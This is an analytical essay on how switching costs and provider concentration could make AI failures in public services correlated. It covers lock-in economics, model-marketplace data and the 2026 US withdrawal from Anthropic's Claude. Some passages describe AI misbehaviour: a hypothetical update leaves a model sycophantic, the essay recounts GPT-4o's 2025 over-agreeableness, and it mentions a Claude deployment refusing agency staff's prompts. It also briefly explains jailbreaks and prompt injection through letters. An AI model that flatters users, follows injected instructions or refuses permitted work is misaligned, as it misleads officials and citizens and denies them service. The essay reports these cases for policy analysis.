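# Switching costs and provider concentration as sources of correlated AI failure

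## The claim that lock-in makes AI failures correlated

Many public services now run on artificial intelligence (AI) models that a few companies train and sell. Changing provider involves *switching costs*, meaning the money, time and retesting required. Some researchers worry that these costs keep many services on the same few models, so that one fault affects all of them at once. Failures are *correlated* when they happen together more often than they would if services failed independently.

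Suppose a tax office, a hospital and a benefits agency all use one company's model. The tax office uses it to draft replies to taxpayers, the hospital to summarise patients' notes, and the agency to pick out letters from people who need urgent help. The company then releases an update meant to make the model more pleasant, but the updated model agrees too readily with whatever it reads. The tax office's replies include deductions that the rules do not allow. The hospital's summaries repeat the first doctor's guess and leave out the nurse's doubts. The agency's tool misses a letter from someone who is in trouble but politely says there is no hurry. All three systems are still running and responding on time, and none of the offices has a reason to contact the others.

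The scene is fictional, but its parts are ordinary. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a language-model tool that reads about 25,000 letters a day and flags people who may need urgent help, according to its *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*. It also uses a language model to match the illnesses that claimants write down to its own list of conditions. The older software, which compared spellings, matched only 35% of the illnesses correctly, according to DWP's *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching*.

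### The chain behind an AI service

A *provider* trains a model and sells access to it. Training sets the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces in response to a prompt. A *cloud host* runs the model on its computers, an *integrator* builds a working service around it, and a *deployer*, such as a ministry or a hospital, uses that service. One organisation can hold several of these roles. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act similarly assigns separate duties to model providers, system providers and deployers.

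The chatbot in the British government's phone app is a real case. It runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which Amazon hosts on its Bedrock platform, according to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record from October 2025. The Government Digital Service (GDS) is both integrator and deployer. It tested the chatbot on at most 2,000 people before announcing the official launch in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* in May 2026. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports that the app had 563,000 registered users. Other government tools depend on other supply chains. For example, Consult, which sorts replies to public consultations, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*.

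The links in the chain connect through *APIs* (application programming interfaces), fixed sets of requests that one program can send to another over a network. The maintenance guide *Support GOV.UK Chat* describes how the phone app sends a user's question to the chatbot's API, and the chatbot then calls a model through Bedrock. A deployer that reaches a model this way doesn't have the weights, so it can't run the model itself if the provider or the host closes the API.

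A *model update* replaces the weights, or changes the instructions and filters around them. It doesn't have to arrive overnight. The GOV.UK Chat record gives the model's name with a date, 14 May 2025, which identifies one fixed version. That version stays in place until GDS picks another or the provider retires it. Services that ask for the provider's latest model get each change as it ships, so the opening scene describes them best. GDS does expect to change models, and *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a system that can take new ones as they appear.

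An *agent* is a system in which a model pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as opening a case file, filling in a form and sending it, with little human approval along the way. Shelby (2026) points out in *The AI Resilience Gap* that an agent's errors can spread before a person has time to step in.

Most supply chains are longer and harder to see than the one behind GOV.UK Chat. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to map ties among some 4,500 organisations. Its ranking by who supplies whom puts the chipmaker TSMC at the top and US federal agencies near the bottom. The search started from 36 model providers, so the map is less complete elsewhere. In one entry, IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one. A ministry that buys from IBM could therefore depend on OpenAI without having a contract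 with it.

Such a ministry may know little about the risks it has taken on. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives several reasons: suppliers withhold information for commercial reasons, they may not realise they have created a risk, and some risks appear only once the parts are working together. So two agencies can share a provider without either knowing it.

### Kinds of shared failure

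Only some shared failures are *alignment failures*, in which a model acts against what its developer or deployer intended, for example by flattering users, deceiving them or pursuing a task recklessly.

Deployers can lose access to a model even when it works perfectly. The provider's machines may go down, the provider may retire the model, a government may forbid its use, a contract may end in a dispute, or the provider may run out of money. UKCloud, a cloud company that served British public bodies, went into compulsory liquidation in October 2022, and the Cabinet Office put in £20 million to help keep services going while customers moved elsewhere, according to Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* An attacker could also cut off access by flooding a popular API with requests, a danger that the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of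 Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) raised. In all these cases, deployers soon know that they have lost access.

A change in behaviour after an update is harder to spot. Shelby uses the term *silent degradation* for a model that keeps answering on time and in the expected format while its answers get worse. Monitoring that checks only whether the service responds won't detect this. The update might make the model worse at reading handwriting, which is a loss of skill, or make it agree with everyone, as in the opening scene, which is an alignment failure. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively agreeable after a change in training that drew on users' up and down votes. The blogger prue (2025), in *AI in Government*, took the episode as a warning to officials who might rely on such a model for advice.

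An attacker may also find wording that defeats the model itself. In a *jailbreak*, a user gets the model to ignore its restrictions. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in a letter or web page that the model will read. The same wording may then work against every service that uses the model, unless the deployer has added its own defences. GDS has added some and tested them with the UK's AI Security Institute, but concedes in its record that no one can guarantee that every attempt will fail. This is primarily a security failure, because the attacker supplies the bad intention. It also meets the definition of an alignment failure when the model then acts against its deployer.

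A model's standing bias or disposition is present from its first day in service, and the services that use the model share it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed mathematically that a group of decision-makers who all adopt one algorithm can end up with worse decisions overall, even if that algorithm is the more accurate choice for each of them alone. This can happen without a faulty update or an attack. Whether a shared disposition counts as an alignment failure also depends on the case, since a habit of telling officials what they want to hear is one, while a poor grasp of Welsh is a limit of skill. A disposition can also affect the safety checks. In GOV.UK Chat, language models both write the answers and judge whether they meet the required standard, and the record lists only Claude Sonnet 4.

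### Lock-in, concentration and monoculture

The argument depends on distinguishing lock-in, concentration and monoculture, which people tend to confuse. *Lock-in* occurs when a deployer's switching costs exceed what it would gain by moving, so it stays with a provider it would not choose if it were starting over. *Concentration* is the degree to which services depend on a small number of providers; economists often measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. *Monoculture*, a term from farming, means that many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models similar enough to make the same errors.

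*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that a single attack could cascade through most of the world's computers, because nearly all of them ran Microsoft Windows and the tight coupling of Windows with programs such as Office kept customers from leaving. It proposed that no operating system run on more than half the machines in a government or a critical industry.

A market can have lock-in, provider concentration or correlated failures without having the others. Suppose five hospital groups of equal size each use a different provider, and each has spent years testing its provider's model and training staff to use it. Suppose also that the five models err in different ways. Every group is locked in, but each provider serves only a fifth of the market, and a bad update affects one group.

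Now suppose all five buy from a single provider because it is the best this year, but they use quite different models from its catalogue and any of them could leave within a week. This is concentration without lock-in. The provider's bankruptcy would affect all five, while a bad update to one model would affect only those using it. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported Microsoft's announcement that year that Windows Vista would scramble its code to resist viruses and worms, a step toward making one supplier's machines less alike.

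Monoculture can occur without lock-in. Suppose ten small providers start from the same *open-weight* model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, and each adjusts it slightly and sells it under its own name. Deployers can switch freely among the ten, but a flaw in the shared model appears in all ten products. Researchers call the general idea the component sharing hypothesis. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises it as the claim that when decision-makers use the same model, or models with the same training data, the same people are more likely to be shut out by all of them.

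Lock-in can also occur in a part of the supply chain that the buyer is not watching. Ten years after the British government broke up its contracts with large IT integrators, Think Digital Partners' *A decade after breaking up Big IT* (2025) reported a complaint that departments had replaced their dependence on integrators with dependence on cloud platforms. GDS could likewise replace Claude with another model on Bedrock and still depend on Amazon.

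### The argument in five premises

The argument that runs from switching costs to correlated failure, and on to a remedy, needs five premises.

1. *Public services face high switching costs.* Developers fit an application to one model's quirks, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that it may then be costly to "transplant". Evidence that public bodies change provider quickly and cheaply, with retesting included in the bill, would refute the premise. GOV.UK Chat did change once, from the technology behind ChatGPT to Claude, as Civil Service World reports. But that was during development, and moving a live service with a large public may be another matter.

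2. *These costs keep use concentrated.* Concentration has other possible causes. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) puts it down to the expense of training a leading model and to economies of scale, which would leave few providers even if switching were free. The premise fails if cheaper switching leaves market shares where they were, or if customers use their new freedom to crowd onto the best model.

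3. *Services that share a provider fail together.* The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. The premise would be wrong if deployers' own instructions, versions and checks made the same model fail at different times and on different cases. A separate challenge concerns the harm. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of applicants go without work whether employers share an algorithm or not. That reply has less force for a benefits agency, where wrongly refusing one claimant does not open a place for another.

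4. *Services on different providers would fail more independently.* Rival models often have similar designs, overlapping training data and similar training methods, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out. If tests showed rival models making the same mistakes on the same inputs about as often as two copies of one model do, the premise would fall for errors of behaviour. It could still hold for outages.

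5. *Rules or fallbacks can lower the dependence at acceptable cost to safety.* A *fallback* is a second system that a deployer keeps ready in case the first fails or disappears. The premise fails if fallbacks are markedly less safe than the models they replace, or if every extra model brings in more faults than it contains. Michael Gartenberg, an industry analyst, made a related objection in InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*: any popular system attracts attackers, so the alternatives to Windows would become targets as they grew. A fallback is also useless against a fault that nobody has noticed.

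One premise can be false even if the others are true. If switching costs do not cause concentration, the danger of a shared fault remains, but rules that make switching easier will do little to reduce it. If rival models share the same dispositions, a second provider still helps during an outage but protects much less against a shared tendency to flatter users.

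## Switching costs: what ties a public service to a provider

The first premise is that public services face high switching costs. In economics, a buyer faces a switching cost when it has invested in something that works only with its current seller and would have to repeat the investment with a new one. In their survey of the theory, *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) give the examples of equipment, a working relationship and the effort of learning a product. They distinguish learning costs, which a buyer incurs once for each seller, from transaction costs, which it incurs every time it switches. An agency that returns to a former provider therefore faces transaction costs but not learning costs.

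### Bargains first, high prices later

Call the switching cost *s*. Suppose a rival's offer would leave the buyer better off by g₁ in the first year of a contract, g₂ in the second, and so on, and that the buyer discounts future gains at a yearly rate *r*. It moves only if

g₁/(1 + r) + g₂/(1 + r)² + … > s.

If the two products are equally good, the incumbent can therefore charge up to *s* more than the rival over the contract before the buyer leaves.

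In Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model, two identical sellers compete for one buyer over two periods, with no discounting, and neither can promise in the first period what it will charge in the second. Serving the buyer costs c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second. In the second period the rival would charge as little as c₂, so the incumbent charges just under c₂ plus the switching cost, *s*, and keeps the buyer. Both sellers foresee that winning the buyer will bring a later profit of *s*, so they bid the first price down to c₁ − *s*. If each period costs £1 million to serve and *s* is £400,000, the buyer pays £600,000 and then £1.4 million. The total is £2 million, the same as it would be with no switching cost.

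That result depends on the simple set-up. When buyers can choose how much to buy, they buy too much at the low early price and too little at the high later one. *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) showed that early discounts also attract fewer buyers than they otherwise would, because buyers expect a seller with a large market share to charge more later. *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1995) described how every such seller must choose between a low price that wins customers and a high price that profits from the ones it already has. Interest rates and the threat of new entrants affect which price the seller prefers.

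Providers that publish one price list cannot easily charge old customers more than new ones. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that the prices of popular closed models, whose weights the provider does not release, stayed constant throughout the models' lifetimes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, had the same price. So the list prices do not show the predicted jump. But the cheapest model at any given level of ability became much cheaper over the same period, so a customer who stayed on an old model paid more and more relative to the alternatives. Private discounts would not appear in these data.

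Some economists dispute that switching costs raise prices. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2006), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, modelled a market with differing products and imperfect lock-in, and found that switching costs may lower long-run prices. Sellers want to profit from current customers but also to win future ones, and the second motive can be stronger. The published version of the paper used data on packaged goods, where the switching cost is largely a habit of buying the same brand. Cabral (2008), in *Small Switching Costs Lead to Lower Prices*, argued that the result holds fairly generally when switching costs are low. Cabral (2012) later concluded that switching costs strengthen competition where it is already strong and weaken it where it is weak. Farrell and Klemperer had allowed that switching costs could raise or lower prices, but thought higher prices more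 likely.

An agency that has to retest dozens of processes to change providers faces a much higher switching cost than a shopper with a favourite brand, so the condition that the cost be low may well fail. In any case, price matters little to correlated failure. An agency that gets a low price because providers competed for its contract is still tied to a model, and if the same price attracted neighbouring agencies, they are tied to that model too.

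### What an agency would have to redo

Prompts are the most obvious investment. Along with the user's question, a service may send the model pages of standing instructions on tone, rules and exceptions, which developers have adjusted by trial and error until one particular model responded as intended. Another model may respond to "be brief" with a single sentence, or treat an example as a rule. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, list this tuning among the reasons customers might stay with an expensive model when a cheaper one scores better.

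They do not measure how much performance a prompt loses on a new model. A deployer could measure this by running one set of test cases three times: on the old model with its own prompt, on the new model with the same prompt, and on the new model with a rewritten prompt. The difference between the second and third runs shows how much performance rewriting recovers. If the third run still falls short of the first, rewriting has not fully restored performance. Without such figures for a particular service, any estimate of what it would cost to rewrite its prompts is a guess.

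Models that take actions also need tools. The model writes a structured request, for example to look up a claimant's record by reference number, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the answer. Providers use different formats for these requests. Converting between formats usually takes a modest amount of programming, and shared protocols reduce it. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, points to the surrounding work on credentials, access policies, permissions, and the automated pipelines in which developers have embedded the tools. Taboga counts setting up one shared protocol, the Model Context Protocol, among the switching costs.

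Some agencies *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on their own examples. If the model is closed, an agency that changes providers can take its examples but not the fine-tuned model, which runs only where the original provider allows it.

Stored memory also makes switching harder. Taboga notes that chat histories, and the personalisation built on them, do not transfer easily between providers. For an agent, the equivalent is work in progress. Suppose an agent has asked a claimant for a missing payslip and is waiting for the reply. Its notes on the case may be stored in the provider's own format, and even if they are in plain text, the model wrote them for its own later use. The agency could let the old agent finish its open cases while the new one takes fresh ones, but it would have to pay for both in the meantime.

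Staff also get used to a model. Caseworkers may learn that it muddles dates and start checking them. After a switch, they might keep checking dates while the new model makes a different mistake. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, built a mathematical model around a related kind of know-how, the experience a deployer gains in adapting one family of models. In their mathematical model, this experience makes further work on that family cheaper, and the deployer decides whether to leave when a rival arrives.

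In a model by Xu and colleagues, the incumbent sets a fee and decides how much documentation and tooling to publish. Publishing more helps the deployer now, but some of the material would also help it adopt the rival's model later. If the deployer learns little from experience, the incumbent charges a high fee, publishes everything and accepts that the deployer will leave. If the deployer learns more, the incumbent keeps the fee high but publishes less. If it learns a great deal, the incumbent cuts the fee, as in an introductory offer, because heavy use now builds up experience that will keep the deployer from leaving. The incumbent finds it harder to keep a deployer that can carry its experience to another model. Under some conditions, the incumbent responds to a small government subsidy for model use by raising its fee by more than the subsidy. These results were derived from assumptions,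 not observed in a market, but they suggest that governments paying for AI adoption should monitor what providers charge.

Retesting may be the largest switching cost for a public service. The agency needs evidence that the new model handles its letters, claims or notes properly, including the rare cases in which a mistake does most harm. If experts have already marked 2,000 letters as urgent or not urgent, the agency can reuse those labels to test any model. Internal tests that organisations have tuned to a specific model, which Taboga mentions, are less reusable, because tests built around the old model's known errors can miss the new model's errors. An agency that uses a language model to grade the answers, as GDS does, may also have to replace and recheck the grader.

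The new system then needs security accreditation, a formal decision that it may handle a given kind of data. The decision depends on where the data goes, who can see it and how the supplier protects it. Public administrations also need a supplier they can hold liable, as Taboga observes, and downloaded weights do not provide one. This is more a preference than a switching cost, because an agency choosing its first model would have the same need.

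An agency that has committed to spending a certain amount with one cloud host may lose a discount if it buys a model elsewhere. Farrell and Klemperer treat loyalty discounts as contractual switching costs, which bind the buyer even though leaving would use up no extra labour or equipment. The choice of host can also narrow the choice of model. In the period that Demirer and colleagues studied, Amazon and Google sold Anthropic's models on their clouds and Microsoft sold OpenAI's. Microsoft later added Anthropic's, so an agency on its cloud could switch from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's while keeping its cloud contract and perhaps much of its security approval.

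Several of these costs arise even when the agency stays with its provider. Farrell and Klemperer give the example of IBM, whose customers faced switching costs between IBM's own computers until the company made a compatible range. If a provider retires a model, its customers have to check their prompts and repeat their tests on the replacement. Because they face these costs even if they stay, only the extra cost of going elsewhere ties them to the provider. Leaving therefore adds less cost when a model is retired than at other times.

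### An agency with 30 workflows

An imaginary agency uses one provider's model in 30 workflows, such as sorting letters and drafting replies. Staff need 2 weeks to rewrite each workflow for a rival's model and 3 weeks to revalidate it. At £2,000 a week, that costs £10,000 per workflow, or £300,000 in all. Accreditation adds £100,000, bringing the total to £400,000. The rival would save the agency only £300,000 over the contract, so the agency stays locked in to its current provider.

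| What changes | Cost of moving | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £400,000 | Stays |
| Rewriting takes 1 week instead of 2 | £340,000 | Stays |
| Accreditation is free | £300,000 | Breaks even |
| Revalidation takes 1 week instead of 3 | £280,000 | Moves |

Reusable tests could produce the change in the last row. The agency starts to gain from moving once revalidation takes less than about 1.3 weeks per workflow. But if the savings arrived as £100,000 at the end of each of three years, and the agency discounted them at 3.5% a year, they would be worth about £280,160 today, and the agency would gain only about £160 by moving.

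Once the cost of moving falls to £280,000, the incumbent can also keep the agency by offering a discount of slightly more than £20,000. The agency then pays less but stays on the same model, so cheaper switching has improved its bargaining position without spreading services across more providers.

The agency's calculation also leaves out the benefits to others. Suppose that leaving a widely shared provider would reduce the risk of a joint failure, and that this is worth £150,000 to other public bodies. The move would then bring total benefits of £450,000 at a cost of £400,000, even without reusable tests. The agency would still stay, because it would bear the whole cost and receive only £300,000 of the benefit.

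### What buyers do when switching is easy

Much of the evidence on actual switching comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers reach hundreds of models through one API. Switching models there can be as simple as changing a name in a request. OpenRouter measures use in *tokens*, fragments of text roughly a word long.

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, followed daily use on the site from January to April 2025, around the release of three models. Developers took up the new models quickly, and demand settled within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell, but use of rival companies' models did not obviously fall. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew fast without visibly taking customers from anyone. Fradkin found it puzzling that demand persisted where switching looked so easy. Developers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even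 though it cost $3 per million tokens against $1.25 and, without its reasoning mode, scored 60.4% on a coding test against the Google model's 72.9%.

Fradkin also found a good deal of *multihoming*, the use of two or more models at the same time. Four popular apps each sent work to a mix of models, though the mix could come from users who each stick to one. Demirer and colleagues, whose study supersedes Fradkin's, looked at individual firms on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025, but most of those firms still gave over 90% of their work to a single model. The researchers interpret this as experimentation. The 50% figure also overstates firms' independence from any one provider, because OpenAI's were the only widely used models on Azure at the time, and a firm using two of them was still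 relying on OpenAI.

Nagle and Yue found that closed models accounted for about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025, at roughly six times the price of open-weight ("open") models. (Their averages for the summer alone, $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, make it eight times.) Open models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance on a test of graduate-level science. Some did better. Qwen 235B, for example, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on both science and coding questions at about a tenth of the price, but had far fewer users. After allowing for price and test scores, Nagle and Yue estimated that open models received 63% to 88% less use than comparable closed ones.

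The price gap may reflect differences in quality as well as switching costs, though Taboga presents the figures as a sign that switching costs matter economically. OpenRouter removes much of the technical cost of changing model, so incompatible APIs are unlikely to be the main reason its users stayed with closed models. Their existing prompts and tests might still have kept them there, and so might quality. Standard tests reveal little about how often a model invents facts, fails to follow an instruction or breaks down halfway through a long task, and a developer may be willing to pay six times as much to avoid those problems. Nagle and Yue list poor measurement of quality in the same table as switching costs, brand loyalty, legal liability and inattention, and say that they cannot separate them. Demirer and colleagues, who found open models about 90% cheaper at the same measured ability,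 also do not settle the question. Nagle went further in an interview with MIT Sloan, saying that "most organizations don't need to be paying six times as much".

Inferring switching costs from behavior can be misleading. Farrell and Klemperer report an older study's estimate that households changing their brand of breakfast cereal behaved as if the switch cost them $3.43, more than the price of any box. Households don't actually pay this amount to switch, so the estimate measures their reluctance, whatever its cause.

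On OpenRouter, closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of traffic in January 2026 to 23% in July, by Taboga's estimate. The investor Tunguz similarly puts open models at 69.1% in a recent snapshot. Taboga concludes that users are not permanently stuck, and cites Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. But the totals don't show how many existing customers moved. Weekly use of the four companies' closed models nearly tripled over those six months, from 4.6 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion, while use of everything else rose from 2.9 trillion to 44.8 trillion. Most of the shift could have come from new work going to open models while old work stayed where it was. Switching-cost theory would predict this, since new buyers lose nothing by choosing the cheaper seller.

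This is weak evidence about a benefits agency. OpenRouter handled only about 1% of the market or less, and its traffic came disproportionately from programming tools and apps in which users chat with invented characters. Its users chose a service designed for moving between models, whereas Nagle and Yue point out that organisations worried about security tend to contract directly with a provider. A developer on OpenRouter can try another model in an afternoon and switch back if it disappoints, while an agency may need months of testing and formal approval before using a new model on real letters. The agency's switching costs are probably higher, but the OpenRouter data can't be used to estimate by how much.

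Evidence from an earlier technology, mainframe computers, is closer to the agency's position. Farrell and Klemperer describe a 1993 study by Greenstein of how US federal agencies bought mainframes in the 1970s. The agencies tended to buy again from their existing vendor, even after Greenstein allowed for other reasons that vendor might have suited them, and Greenstein suggested that switching costs were an important part of the explanation. A similar study of AI contracts would compare agencies buying their first model with agencies renewing. If both groups chose the same provider equally often for similar work, quality or trust would be the more likely explanation. If the renewing agencies stayed with providers that first-time buyers did not choose, that would point to lock-in.

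## Two forced withdrawals in 2026

Purchasing records show what agencies do when they are free to stay with a provider, but two US government orders in 2026 removed that freedom. In February the government told its own agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude. In June it restricted two new Anthropic models on national security grounds, and Anthropic shut them off for every customer. Neither event began with a model misbehaving in a public service, so they provide evidence about loss of access but little about alignment failure.

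### The dispute over what Claude could do

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. That November, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, which builds data systems for the military, announced a partnership to supply Claude for classified work, according to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). According to Ma's *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic was the only AI company cleared for classified settings until Elon Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon was using Google's and OpenAI's models only on unclassified systems.

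The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Because clearance takes so long, the military's reliance on one model may have owed more to a shortage of cleared rivals than to the cost of switching from Claude.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for everyday AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that existing law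 did not account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

The Pentagon held that the military and the law should decide how to use a weapon or a tool, and that a supplier should have no veto. In a memo on 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, added that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the model might "drift" as the company introduced new data. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

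The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no technical basis for the fear that Anthropic could interfere with its model remotely. Once Anthropic hands over a finished model, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. Anthropic delivers each new version as a separate model, which the Pentagon and the cloud hosts test before they approve it. This arrangement protects a deployer from sudden bad updates. It also lets the deployer keep using the model if it has a dispute with the provider, until the model becomes too old to be useful.

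The government's lawyers also cited a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was the closest the dispute came to a model failing a public service. A commercial version of Claude had refused some of the staff's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the court saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

### Civilian agencies left within days

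On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either label the company a "supply chain risk" and bar it from defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat treated Claude as essential, although the first assumed that the military could do without it.

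Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and agencies in a similar position six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label the same day and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove the company's products within 180 days, by 1 September.

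Civilian agencies quickly cut off Claude too. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of the order, and the General Services Administration withdrew Anthropic's models from USAi, its platform for offering AI to other agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of that week. The US District Court for the Northern District of California named at least a dozen civilian bodies that cut off Claude, stopped work involving it or refused to approve it. None of them had been negotiating over autonomous weapons, but they lost the model because they used the same provider as the Pentagon and answered to the same president.

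The agencies' speed is weak evidence that Claude was easy to replace. An IT department can block a chat assistant in minutes, but the people who used it may then do the work by hand or leave it undone. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". It was apparently still working out which tasks relied on Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration told teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models, so some of that work stopped instead of moving to a rival model.

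The ban also had gaps. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports the court cited, NASA and the National Security Agency soon began deploying it, and the White House budget office started preparing rules for other agencies to follow. NASA had ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's services only weeks earlier. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, and other parts of the department were removing older Anthropic models at the same time.

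### Seven months to replace Claude at the Pentagon

The military found another supplier within hours of the blacklisting, when OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified military networks, as Scientific American reported. According to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), OpenAI later had to amend the agreement, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

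Installing the replacement took much longer. Palantir had built Claude into the Maven Smart System, which draws on classified data to suggest and rank targets. Washington Post sources cited by Capital Brief said the military was using it in the war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's order. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations off Anthropic's products (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

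In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove every Anthropic product by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

The Pentagon as a whole missed its deadline. On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move off Anthropic was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not say whether he was counting systems, users or volume of work. On 5 October an official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. That was 220 days after Trump's order and about five weeks after the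 deadline. Genbeta noted that nobody had explained the delay.

Accounts conflict on when Maven stopped using Claude, and the public evidence does not settle the matter. Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources, mostly anonymous former defence officials and contractors, said that Claude was still in Maven until late September, and that the military was using it for intelligence analysis and for operations against Iran. Both accounts could be partly true if Maven's main functions had moved to other models while some teams or linked tools kept Claude. But Michael said "all" the work had moved, and he had a reason to present the move as quick and painless. Some of the BBC's sources were contractors who had worked on the Pentagon's AI projects, and they may also have had interests in the matter.

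One former official told the BBC that such models are not plug and play and that removing one after integration is painful (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Palantir runs Maven, so Sankar knows the system well, but he also has a commercial interest in keeping his customer satisfied.

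Michael went further, saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either, but he offered no test results. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. That comparison is mostly about GenAI.mil, which had no API access and did not let the official build agents, so it is little evidence of how well the new models performed in Maven.

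Michael conceded that, whatever the merits of the dispute, it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model". He worried that a sole provider might fall behind its competitors and leave soldiers with a worse tool, so he proposed using several models. Such multihoming would also have shortened the scramble after 27 February if a second model had already been cleared, connected and tested. A contract with a second provider would not have been enough, as the months after OpenAI's agreement showed.

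Seven months is a poor estimate of how long an ordinary agency would need. The Pentagon had a presidential order, rival providers eager for the work and an incumbent that had offered to help with the handover, which should all have sped up the switch. But it was also fighting a war, and the replacements had to work on classified networks, both of which were likely to slow it. Some units may also have waited in the hope that the dispute would end. As late as 4 March, after Hegseth had formally approved the supply-chain label, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

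The phase-out also kept Claude running while the Pentagon prepared its replacements. A bankruptcy or a long outage might not allow that. If Claude had disappeared from Maven on 27 February, Stanley's estimate suggests the military would have gone without a replacement for more than a month, though in an emergency it might have found a faster, rougher solution.

### The court cases

Anthropic challenged the supply-chain label in two courts because the government had imposed it under two laws. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it, and that the label did not meet the definition in one of those laws. The judge added that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI vendor.

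On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the second law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), the majority held that this law covers the risk of anyone manipulating a product so that it stops working for the government, whatever their motive. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the majority thought the Pentagon could not avoid new versions forever by using models "trapped in amber".

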